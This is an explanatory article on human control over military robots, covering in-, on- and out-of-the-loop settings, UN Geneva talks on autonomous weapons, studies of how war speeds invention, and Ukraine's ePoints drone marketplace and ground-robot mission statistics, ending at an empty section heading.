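# Human control over military robots: how war drives invention, how machines replace soldiers, and whether control can be kept

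## Military robots and the forms of human control

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use on land, at sea or in the air. They include a tracked cart that hauls ammunition to a trench, a drone that a pilot flies from hundreds of kilometres away, and a small missile that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fight. War has repeatedly sped up invention, and some of those inventions move soldiers' tasks to machines. Giving machines many of these tasks raises no great question of principle, but attacking people does, and much of the argument about military robots concerns how much of that task a person has to keep.

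Governments have argued over human control of military robots in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years, according to the news outlet Anews. Part of the trouble is that states still disagree over what counts as an autonomous weapon, as SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found through confidential interviews with state representatives from every UN regional group.

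### Remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons

Military robots are classified by which tasks a person carries out and which the machine does, rather than by how they look. Two drones from the same factory can therefore belong to different classes.

The operator of a remote-controlled weapon watches a video feed, steers, picks the target and fires. Software may help a drone navigate or may outline vehicles on the screen, but the drone still counts as remotely piloted as long as the operator decides whether to attack, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains.

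An automatic weapon responds in a fixed way to a fixed kind of signal. The crudest example is the anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone steps on its pressure plate. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy put into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states later adopted, is far more elaborate. Once its crew has switched it on, it searches for and detects incoming missiles, rates the threat, tracks them, fires and checks whether they have been destroyed, all without operator input. Few people object to it. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) attributes this to the fact that such systems work within strict parameters they cannot alter and mostly shoot at ordnance, which raises few legal or ethical problems.

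An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person carrying out those steps. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that watches over the law of war, use similar definitions. Selecting a target and attacking it are known as the critical functions. The ability to fly itself home does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because flying home is not a critical function.

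These definitions also cover Phalanx. They may even cover the mine, which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, calls autonomous in the sense that it goes off when someone steps on it. So there is no clear border between automatic and autonomous. In everyday use the difference is one of degree, and depends on how much the surroundings can vary between when the weapon is switched on and when it fires. A fast object closing on a warship in open sea is very probably a missile, but a warm, moving, vehicle-sized object on a village road could be many things. The difference does not depend on artificial intelligence, since the Phalanx of 1980 worked without modern machine learning. Newer techniques change what these systems can target and where. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, expects them to spread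 autonomous targeting well beyond missiles and aircraft. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems have so far worked mostly where civilians are absent.

Decision-support systems, a related class of machine, sift images and intercepted signals and recommend targets, which a person or a weapon then attacks. These systems can heavily influence a strike, but lawyers do not treat them as weapons because they apply no force themselves.

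### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack on a fleeting target into steps. In American and NATO usage, these are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Five simpler steps are enough here. Suppose a unit is hunting a truck that carries rockets.

A person or machine first has to find a possible target, such as an object that a sensor registers at the edge of a wood, and then identify it as a rocket launcher rather than, say, a timber lorry. The next step is to decide whether to attack, which depends on orders, the law and who else is nearby. After a strike, the unit assesses whether the launcher is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else, and whether to fire again.

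A person can act at each of these steps and long before the first. Commanders decide which kinds of target a campaign may attack, and staff officers check the intelligence behind each candidate. Sari stresses that selection in military practice is this whole process of narrowing down targets, so even a very autonomous weapon performs only the last part. The word "select" also slightly overstates what the machine does. It compares sensor readings with a stored description, the target profile, and proceeds when the match is close enough.

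The Harpy, an Israeli missile that attacks radars, is a clear example. Sari analyses it in a shorter essay for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the missile into an area without knowing where any radar stands. It circles until it detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the missile breaks off its attack. People decided beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match has to be, but nobody chose the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

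### Three duties in law

The law of armed conflict, or humanitarian law, places three duties on attackers. They must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, including checking that the target is military.

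These duties, which lawyers call distinction, proportionality and precautions, bind people. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Geneva negotiators (the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems), records their provisional agreement that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and not on machines.

The duty to check a target concerns the actual object the weapon is about to hit, which makes it hard to apply to the Harpy. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether a particular object is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. If the machine singles out the object after launch, nobody can finish the check before launch. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation and that the machine has to do part of the checking. The ICRC holds that machines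 cannot take over the legal judgement. It places that judgement at activation, when users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and running time, will be lawful. This is why it wants tight limits on area and running time. Under either view, it matters a great deal at which step human involvement ends.

### One robot in four settings

Our example is an imaginary ground robot, a tracked vehicle the size of a small car, with a machine gun, a camera and a radio. A platoon expects enemy armoured vehicles along a road and has posted the robot to watch it. The robot's hardware stays the same throughout the example.

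The simplest form of control is remote control, in which a soldier steers the robot by hand. For example, she sits in a cellar two kilometres back with a screen and a controller, scans the road through the robot's camera, sees a vehicle, identifies it, aims and fires. The robot keeps her out of danger, but she still performs all five steps herself.

Now the platoon switches on software that scans the road and marks anything resembling an armoured vehicle. The gun turns to follow the mark but fires only when the soldier presses a button, so it does not fire if she falls asleep. She must approve each shot separately. The software finds the vehicle and suggests an identification, which she is supposed to confirm before deciding whether to fire. Soldiers and diplomats describe her as being "in the loop".

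A small change to the software leaves her with only a veto. The robot marks a vehicle, tracks it, and after ten seconds opens fire unless she presses stop. She is now "on the loop". Her screen may look almost the same, and she may know just as much about the road, but an attack no longer requires her consent. If she falls asleep, the gun fires. Because the robot selects and attacks the target itself, it already works as an autonomous weapon in this setting.

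In the last setting, the platoon loads a profile of the vehicles it is hunting, draws a box on a map, sets a six-hour limit and sends the robot off with its radio silent. Nobody can then approve or stop a shot. This is called "out of the loop", which is slightly misleading because people still shaped the attack before release. They chose the profile, the area, the time limit and how closely a vehicle must match the profile before the robot fires. They cannot know which vehicle the robot will fire on, or exactly when and where, and they will learn the result only if the robot comes back or someone goes to look.

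The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful and recur throughout the debate, but they are not agreed legal categories. They also group together very different degrees of control. An operator with ten seconds to veto a shot and an operator with half a second are both "on the loop", but only the first has much chance to intervene. An operator "in the loop" who approves everything the software marks adds little more control. How much control a person has depends on how the machine is designed, how a unit uses it, and whether the person can intervene before it fires.

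### The Geneva characterisation

Diplomats in Geneva have settled on a working characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system, avoiding the word "definition". In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, such a system is an integrated combination of at least one weapon and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those steps. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so the platoon's robot counts even though somebody loaded its target profile. Despite the word "lethal", a system also counts if a given use only injures people or damages objects. States may revise the wording or exclude certain types of system later.

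The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the text much weaker than earlier drafts, though it still contained a characterisation. Hours before the adoption, the chair of the talks explained how states should read that paragraph. He said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose its makers designed it for. His remarks appear in an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record.

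He also explained an exclusion that was missing from the December draft. A weapon falls outside the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a "specific group of targets". A familiar example is the fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself after a gunner picks a tank and launches the missile at it. US policy calls weapons intended to engage only such targets "semi-autonomous".

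The exclusion worried several delegations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Bangladesh wanted the phrase changed to "a group of specific targets", since a "specific group" might mean a whole category from which the machine chooses its own targets. Ireland was concerned that the longer and further a weapon travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. The chair's reading partly addresses Bangladesh's concern. He said that a particular formation that soldiers have identified is a specific group, but a class of objects from which the system makes its own choice is not. A weapon that selects from such a class, he said, stays within the characterisation.

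Sending the platoon's robot against three armoured vehicles that a scout has seen behind a barn probably falls outside, while sending it against any armoured vehicle in the box on the map falls inside. The approval setting is harder to place. A robot with all four settings built in is capable of the fourth even while its crew approves each shot, so the chair's emphasis on capability would seem to bring it in. But the soldier in the cellar determines each target, which suggests it falls outside.

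None of this establishes how much human control is enough. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", the United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the December draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The meaning of all three phrases is still disputed.

### Control of the weapon and control of the army

So far, "control" has meant that a person, such as the soldier in the cellar or her commander, can determine what the weapon fires at. The word also has an older political sense, which is a society's control over its armed forces. A society has this control when a parliament, a government answerable to voters, the courts and, to some extent, the public can decide whether the army fights, against whom and for how long.

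Political control and control of the weapon can each exist without the other. A ruler might send a hundred hand-steered robots against a crowd of protesters. The operators would have perfect control of the guns, but society would have no control over the ruler. In the opposite case, political control works, and a parliament debates a war at length, votes for it, and approves the purchase of robots that nobody can recall after release, which leaves little control over the weapons themselves.

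Robots also affect the political question, since a government that risks fewer of its soldiers may find it easier to start or continue a fight. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 mentions a lower threshold for conflict, along with the spread of such weapons to unauthorised recipients and non-state groups. The four settings have little to do with the lower threshold, because a remote-controlled robot keeps its operator out of the line of fire just as well as an autonomous one does.

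## How war speeds up invention

When a country goes to war, its army suddenly needs certain goods in large numbers and soon, so anyone with a workable design can count on a buyer. The state pays for research that few firms would risk their own money on. Officials shorten or skip tests, tenders and approvals, because a weapon that arrives after the battle is worth little. Soldiers try the new device within days or weeks and tell its makers what broke. Meanwhile the enemy looks for a way to counter it, and when they find one, the makers have to start again.

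War, like a flood, creates urgent demand and prompts government spending, but unlike most other emergencies, it involves an enemy who adapts to new defences. During the Second World War, the United States funded work on both radar and ways to counter it. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar, while a laboratory at nearby Harvard looked for ways to defeat radar, as Gross and Sampat (2023) recount in *America, Jump-Started*.

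### The tournament model

By the 1700s Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons, although the technology came from China and armies across Eurasia used it expertly. Historians usually attribute this to competition between European states, but rulers elsewhere competed too. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) used a simple tournament model to look for the conditions under which competition leads to better weapons.

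Two rulers fight over a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. They put in military effort z1 and z2, and each unit of effort costs them c1 and c2. These costs include the political trouble of raising taxes. Each ruler wins with a probability equal to his share of the total effort, so the first ruler can expect to gain

P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1 × z1.

He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. In symbols, he stops where P × z2/(z1 + z2)² = c1. The second ruler stops where P × z1/(z1 + z2)² = c2. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives the total effort:

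z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs each ruler 1. Total effort is then 100/2 = 50, or 25 each. Each ruler wins half the time, and together they spend half the prize's value fighting over it. If both halved their effort to 12.5, each would still win half the time and be better off. But if only one ruler cut back to 12.5, the other would do best by spending about 23 and winning nearly two times in three, so neither can safely cut back alone.

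Effort falls when the rivals are badly matched. If a unit of effort costs the second ruler 3 instead of 1, total effort drops from 50 to 25. The first ruler supplies three quarters of it, and the second can expect a net gain of only 6.25. If merely keeping an army costs him more than that, he stays out. The first ruler then has no rival and little reason to make an effort. A rich empire with weak neighbours may therefore improve its weapons more slowly than two middling kingdoms that keep fighting each other.

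Effort leads to innovation through learning by doing. Hoffman treats each unit of effort as one chance to find an improvement of random quality, and the ruler keeps the best. More effort means more tries and, on average, a better best result. For instance, if possible improvements are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single try yields 0.5 on average, the best of four yields 0.8, and the best of nine yields 0.9. Rivals then copy what worked, and the next war starts from a higher level. Returns fall, as the example shows, when rulers approach the limit of what current knowledge allows. More fighting then helps little until new science raises the limit.

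In Hoffman's account, Europe had rulers of roughly similar strength who fought constantly with guns and could raise taxes with little political difficulty. China's emperors spent much of their effort fighting mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use, so their wars taught them less about guns. The model covers weapons, not prosperity. Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's later book on the subject, notes that Hoffman does not claim that war and empire made Europe richer. Kings chose how much to spend on war, but their subjects bore most of the cost.

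### Artificial limbs in two wars

Hoffman's model describes effort by rulers, but private people who see a market do much of the inventing in a war. The American Civil War left an estimated 35,000 surviving amputees on the Union side alone. The 1860 census of manufacturing counted five makers of artificial limbs in the country, and by 1865 there were at least 17. James Hanger, who lost a limb in the first skirmishes of the war, invented and built a replacement within six months, and the company he founded still exists.

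Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, used the market for artificial limbs to measure how inventors respond to sudden demand. They counted American patents for artificial limbs before and during the Civil War and the First World War, and compared the change with that in other medical and mechanical fields. Patents for limbs rose by about 95 log points more than the others, to roughly 2.6 times the level expected from the other fields. Different comparison groups gave between 85 and 102 log points. No field in the comparison group grew as much as artificial limbs in the Civil War, and very few did in the First World War, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the study covers only two wars.

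The researchers also studied what inventors were trying to improve. They read about 1,200 patents closely, noted whether each one stressed things like cost, simplicity or comfort, and trained software to do the same for some 750,000 more. Inventors' priorities depended on who was buying and how. In the Civil War, the Union government paid a fixed $75 for an artificial leg and $50 for an arm, and makers could not charge the soldier extra. One leading manufacturer told the government that a leg cost him $150 to make. Inventors responded by looking for cheaper ways to produce limbs, and the share of limb patents that stressed such features more than doubled. The shift was stronger for arms, because the government's price left makers worse off on arms than on legs.

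Civil War veterans chose their own artificial limbs from a list that army physicians had approved, and inventors of the period focused more on comfort. By the First World War, doctors and officials made most of the choices, and they wanted the men back at work. Inventors then focused less on comfort and more on attachments for hammering, welding and woodworking. (The American figures for these attachments are borderline statistically significant, but British patents show the same shift.) Buyers thus had a large influence on what improved. The same should be true of military robots. If buyers ask for range and a low price, makers have little commercial reason to improve the stop button.

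Neither boom lasted. European governments built up their own limb industries after 1918, and most Union veterans took cash instead of a replacement limb once they had the choice. Clemens and Rogers suspect that the limbs were still not very good, despite the many patents.

### State money and American research, 1940–1945

Radar and the atomic bomb needed government funding, not just a promising market. Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared that public money would threaten their freedom. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and several colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a research committee. The next year, the committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

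The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) contracted out most of its research, signing 2,254 contracts with 461 firms, universities and other contractors at a cost of more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share. Research also shifted towards radar, which made up 6.6 per cent of the patents from OSRD work but only 0.2 per cent of American patents between 1933 and 1940.

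To see what happened after 1945, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one county and one field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home to MIT and Harvard. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970. Where the share was twice as large, inventors were filing 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By 1970, inventors in the clusters most involved in the war effort were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those in clusters without OSRD work.

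In Middlesex County, an extreme case, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level afterward, and by 1965 stood at more than ten times that level. New firms appeared, other firms moved in, and researchers learned from one another. The wartime inventors and direct sequels to their inventions were not the main source of the later growth. Federal money after the war helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

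Gross and Sampat give two reasons to doubt that officials simply picked places and fields that were about to take off anyway. Patenting followed the same trend in the heavily funded clusters as in the others until 1940, and OSRD chose projects that would help win the current war, with little thought for later markets. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it regarded the rockets as weapons for a future war. Gross and Sampat also checked whether military factories had boosted the same places, and found little evidence that they had.

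Gross and Sampat point out another limitation, which is harder to remove. Their comparison measures how far some clusters pulled ahead of others. If a physicist leaves Ohio for a radar laboratory in Massachusetts and never goes back, the gap widens even though the country has no more physicists than before. They do find that American patenting rose relative to foreign patenting after the war in the fields OSRD had funded, which suggests a national gain as well. But their foreign data come from Britain and France, which were bombed or occupied during the war, so the comparison is imperfect.

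OSRD also relaxed the usual rules, and many of its contracts let companies keep the patents on research that taxpayers had funded. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained that the money went to big business and a handful of universities. He believed these arrangements had slowed wartime technology.

Military research money may also displace private research, an effect economists call crowding out. If a ministry hires an industry's best engineers, for example, companies might do less research of their own. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, tested this with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. They used only the part of each change in public research funding that they could predict from swings in defence research spending, because those swings depend more on military priorities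 than on a particular industry's prospects. Simply comparing industries that received more public money with those that received less could mislead, since governments may favour industries that are already doing well.

The study found that government-funded research increased private research instead of crowding it out. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10 per cent, privately funded research there rose by 5 to 6 per cent. These are percentages of two different sums, so they don't mean that each public euro brought in half a private euro. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the extra research raised productivity. These results concern the defence budgets of countries that were mostly not fighting for survival, and may not apply to a government that has called up half the country's engineers.

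### Sombart, Ruttan and Nef

The argument that war drives progress is more than a century old. Werner Sombart, a German economist, argued in *War and Capitalism* (1913) that the standing armies of early modern Europe helped to create large-scale industry. They needed thousands of identical coats and muskets at once, and small workshops could not easily supply such orders. Vernon Ruttan, an American economist, made a similar case in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). He traced the military's part in six technologies, among them mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet. He concluded that most would have come considerably later without military research and purchases.

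John Nef, an economic historian at Chicago, had argued against Sombart in *War and Human Progress* (1950). He thought industry owed more to long periods of relative peace than to war. England's coal and metal industries expanded greatly between about 1540 and 1640, when the country saw less fighting than much of the Continent. Armies then adopted what civilians had developed for civilian purposes. War might speed up the development of a particular device, Nef thought, but it also used up the wealth and attention that invention requires.

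The First World War offers some support for Nef. Gross and Sampat note that it disrupted American universities and firms by drawing scientists out of their laboratories. In the Second World War, OSRD paid researchers to work on military problems in laboratories, many of them at universities, which may partly explain why that effort had such lasting effects.

Ruttan's kind of evidence has another weakness, because he began with technologies that succeeded. OSRD's attempt to make penicillin synthetically began with high hopes and failed, and far fewer people remember it than remember radar. Gross and Sampat partly avoid this problem by counting every patent they could trace to OSRD. But nobody can count the inventions that the same scientists would have made between 1940 and 1945 if there had been no war.

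It is hard to say which inventions are military, and the answer depends partly on how far back one traces their origins. The small quadcopters that both armies bought in large numbers early in the war in Ukraine came from the consumer market. The FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot flies through a camera in its nose, also came largely from that market, and hobbyists had raced such drones for years. University researchers and internet companies did most of the work behind modern image recognition, often on graphics chips designed for video games. Yet many of those consumer drones navigate by GPS, which the American military built, and the US Navy helped pay for early research on neural networks in the 1950s.

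The evidence is strongest for the claim that war helps bring existing ideas into production, which is more modest than either Sombart's claim or Ruttan's. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it took the war to get it produced on a large scale. OSRD likewise took up microwave radar when work on it was stuck. War also affects which ideas are developed, because its timetable favours those that will be ready soon. These studies cannot show whether a country ends up richer than it would have been in peace.

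### Ukraine's points and its online weapons market

Ukraine has turned several parts of this process into a purchasing system. Its combat units earn credits (ePoints) for missions they can prove they carried out, and spend them in an online shop, Brave1 Market. The current version of the scheme started on 1 August 2025.

When a drone crew hits a Russian tank, its unit submits the video, and officials check it and credit points to the unit's account. The commander compares cameras, prices and delivery times in the catalogue and orders what the unit needs. A state purchasing agency signs the contract and pays, and the manufacturer ships straight to the unit. The defence analyst Christian Mölling explains in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that the soldiers get no prize money and that the army's regular supplies continue alongside the scheme. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, carrying supplies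 and evacuating casualties, so a unit can use a ground robot it already has to earn points towards another.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* that more than 400 units received around 500,000 drones, ground robots, and electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems in the first twelve months. The ministry says combat commanders could for the first time choose their units' equipment themselves.

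Ukraine has removed some of the usual paperwork for buying military equipment. Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a Marketplace of the Latest Technologies for the Ukrainian Military* reported that when the market opened, before the ministry linked it to the points, units could already use their own funds to buy products that had not yet been formally registered. The state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media says deliveries through the purchasing agency's ordering system are up to four times as fast as traditional procurement.

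Makers can also see live figures on where their drone or robot ranks, how many missions it has completed and which units use it most, according to *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. The state uses the same kind of data to decide what to buy centrally. In *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, the Ministry of Defence says it combines the results with information from its battlefield software to set requirements for those larger purchases.

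The ministry also changes the points it awards as Russia changes its tactics. In September 2025, when Russia was relying more on small groups of infantry, it doubled the points for hitting Russian soldiers. In April 2026 it made hitting a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as hitting an infantryman. Russia has since been sending jet-powered attack drones, and in December 2026 the ministry offered short-range air defence units five times the usual points for hitting one, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. Since March 2026 an "innovation multiplier" has also given extra points for new ways of using uncrewed machines. In terms of Hoffman's model, the ministry is adjusting the prize to direct effort where it wants it.

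The system is biased towards whatever a camera can confirm. The ministry also publishes monthly rankings of units. One battalion, whose commander spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), came first in January and sixth in May. A unit in a quiet sector may have few targets to film but still need drones, and Mölling warns against treating a low score as a sign of low need.

Mölling finds that soldiers often stick to brands they know, which is sensible when their lives depend on the product but makes it hard for new companies to sell to them. The purchasing agency has tried to make lesser-known products more prominent in the catalogue. In April 2026 it also announced advance payments, although new suppliers have to spend three months in the system before they can get one. Rules presented in March set aside a fifth of the money for the army's central drone purchases for new technology and testing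 it.

In September 2026 part of the loop stalled. Censor.NET's *State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"* reports a complaint from Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, that companies had delivered equipment and were still waiting for their money. The smaller ones needed it for wages and parts. He blamed a law passed in June that requires a parliamentary committee to approve the general uses of the funds behind the points but sets no deadline. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense ministry assures payment of all obligations to manufacturers under ePoints program*, the ministry promised to pay everything it owed. It blamed technical delays caused by a plan to refinance the scheme with European Union credit and by coming changes in the point system. The committee denied that it was the cause. Parliamentary approval of spending is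 an ordinary form of political control over an army, and if Fedirko is right, it also slowed the supply of drones.

### How fast designs change

Ukrainian officers and manufacturers often describe designs that last a few weeks or months before the other side counters them. This may well be true of some parts, such as radios, which have to cope with new kinds of jamming. But the official figures on Brave1 Market do not measure how long designs last.

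*Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, by Digital State UA, reported that the first unit to order under the new scheme had its drones in six days. *Amazon for war*, by the news agency UNN, gave 10 to 20 days at a later stage. According to *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026), the ministry's average for goods in stock was seven days by August 2026 and about eight in November. These figures measure delivery time and don't show how recent a drone's design is.

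The catalogue has also grown quickly, from over 150 models at the start to more than 1,100 items in August 2026 and 1,800 in November. The total shows how much variety there is, but not how much of it is new, because some added entries may be older products that their makers have only now listed. A maker can also change the radio and software in a drone without adding anything to the catalogue.

Order figures are slightly better evidence of how war speeds up invention, because they show how quickly demand changes. Units ordered more than 590,000 drones in the first nine months of 2026. Interceptors, which hunt other drones, were the most popular kind, and monthly orders for fixed-wing attack drones peaked at six times their level at the start of the year. These swings suggest that units respond quickly to what the enemy is doing, though they may be switching between existing designs.

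The reported totals are hard to reconcile. In September 2026 the ministry put orders since August 2025 at 51.9 billion hryvnias, or about $1.2 billion at roughly 44 hryvnias to the dollar. Two months later Mukhina reported orders of over $2 billion. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since units had ordered only a little over 5 billion hryvnias' worth in June, then a monthly record. The larger figure may include purchases that units made without points.

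Measuring design speed properly would require the date of every new version of a drone and its success rate before and after the change. Researchers could then measure the time from a new jammer's first appearance until a drone that can get past it reaches the front. The ministry probably holds some of this data, since it already tracks the missions that each product completes. It has good military reasons not to publish it, because Russia would benefit from knowing how long its jammers stay useful.

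## Robots in place of soldiers, from the first remote vehicles to Ukraine

Armies have tried to use uncrewed vehicles against the enemy for more than a century. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, mentions the Schneider Crocodile, an armed remote-controlled vehicle used by the French army in the First World War. In the 1930s Soviet engineers fitted light tanks with radio controls, so that a crew in another tank several hundred metres behind could steer them and fire their weapons. From that distance, the crew could hardly see a ditch or tree stump in front of the empty tank. The Red Army sent some of these tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, with little success.

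Germany's Goliath, which entered service in 1942, was a knee-high tracked vehicle carrying 60 kilograms or more of explosives. A soldier steered it by cable towards a tank or bunker and detonated it. German factories built more than 7,000, but the Goliath was slow and thinly armoured, and cutting the cable stopped it.

Bomb-disposal robots were much more useful. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops used several thousand small tracked machines, such as the PackBot and the Talon, to inspect and destroy roadside bombs. The work suits remote control because a bomb stays where it is and the operator can work slowly. The US Army also sent three Talons with machine guns to Iraq in 2007, but they are not known to have fired in combat.

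### Ukraine's missions by month

Ukraine turned to ground robots largely because of Russian FPV drones. These now cover the strip behind the front so densely that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring in supplies or take out the wounded (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The army was also short of people. Livingstone (2026) reported in February, in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

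Orders for robots grew quickly. Ukraine's procurement agency bought about 600 in one year and had contracted about 8,000 partway through the next, according to UAWire's *Ukraine’s Defense Procurement Agency significantly expands ground robotics contracts*. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence had contracted more than 22,000 by the middle of the year, as *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports. (UGV stands for unmanned ground vehicle.)

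Units record their robots' missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and earn points for them. The ministry's monthly totals for 2026 appear in LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026). The November 2025 figure comes from an earlier ministry statement.

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
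| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

Missions increased in the first half of 2026 mainly because more units began using robots. The number of units doing so rose from 117 in January to 230 in early June, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). Missions per unit work out at about 64 in January and 61 in May.

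The ministry has also published a higher count than the table's. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives nearly 168,000 logistics missions by ground robots from March to the end of September, while the table's monthly figures for the same period add up to about 124,000. The higher count may include reports that officials had not checked, or trips that earned no points.

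Sources also disagree about what the robots did in March. The Deccan Herald reported that the more than 9,000 missions that month used robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called them "combat and logistical missions" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). In August, the ministry's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) included the same 9,072 missions in a running total of logistics and evacuation work. The March figure therefore covers missions of all kinds, and most of them were supply runs.

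The number of combat missions is harder to establish. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. If the combat share was the same across the army, about 180 missions in March and 630 in October were combat missions. The real numbers may be lower, since this brigade is one of the keenest on robot assaults.

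### Carrying, evacuating, scouting and mine-laying

Supplies reach a forward position in stages. Lorries take them to a rear depot, pickups carry them closer, and all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles take them further still. Soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot, and some have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Bidochko explains that ground robots took over at the end of this chain, beyond where ordinary vehicles can go at tolerable risk.

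A robot usually carries 200 to 300 kilograms. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 15,000 trips a month, or about 500 a day, to move 300 tonnes. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries.

Flying drones also carry many of the supplies. They made more than a million supply trips between March and the end of September, about six times as many as the ground robots, on the higher count. But they carry much less per trip. If ground robots averaged 200 kilograms a trip, flying drones would have had to average over 33 kilograms to move more in total, and most of Ukraine's heavy multicopters can't lift that much.

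Ground robots also carry wounded soldiers back from the front. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot called Bizon about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. The trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. Another soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him out alive after a 64-kilometre mission.

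These rescues are weak evidence of how common robotic evacuation is. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that it now uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. Yet soldiers from a National Guard regiment put the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 per cent, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Both may be right if the soldiers included ambulance journeys far behind the front, but it is unclear what they counted as a medical evacuation.

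Machines, mainly flying drones, now also do most of the scouting and mine-laying. From March to the end of September, drone crews filed nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance reports and nearly 370,000 reports of laying mines. Ground robots also lay and clear mines, but they make poor scouts because their cameras sit low and a hedge can block the view. Their operators often rely on a flying drone to see what is around the robot.

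### Assaults without infantry

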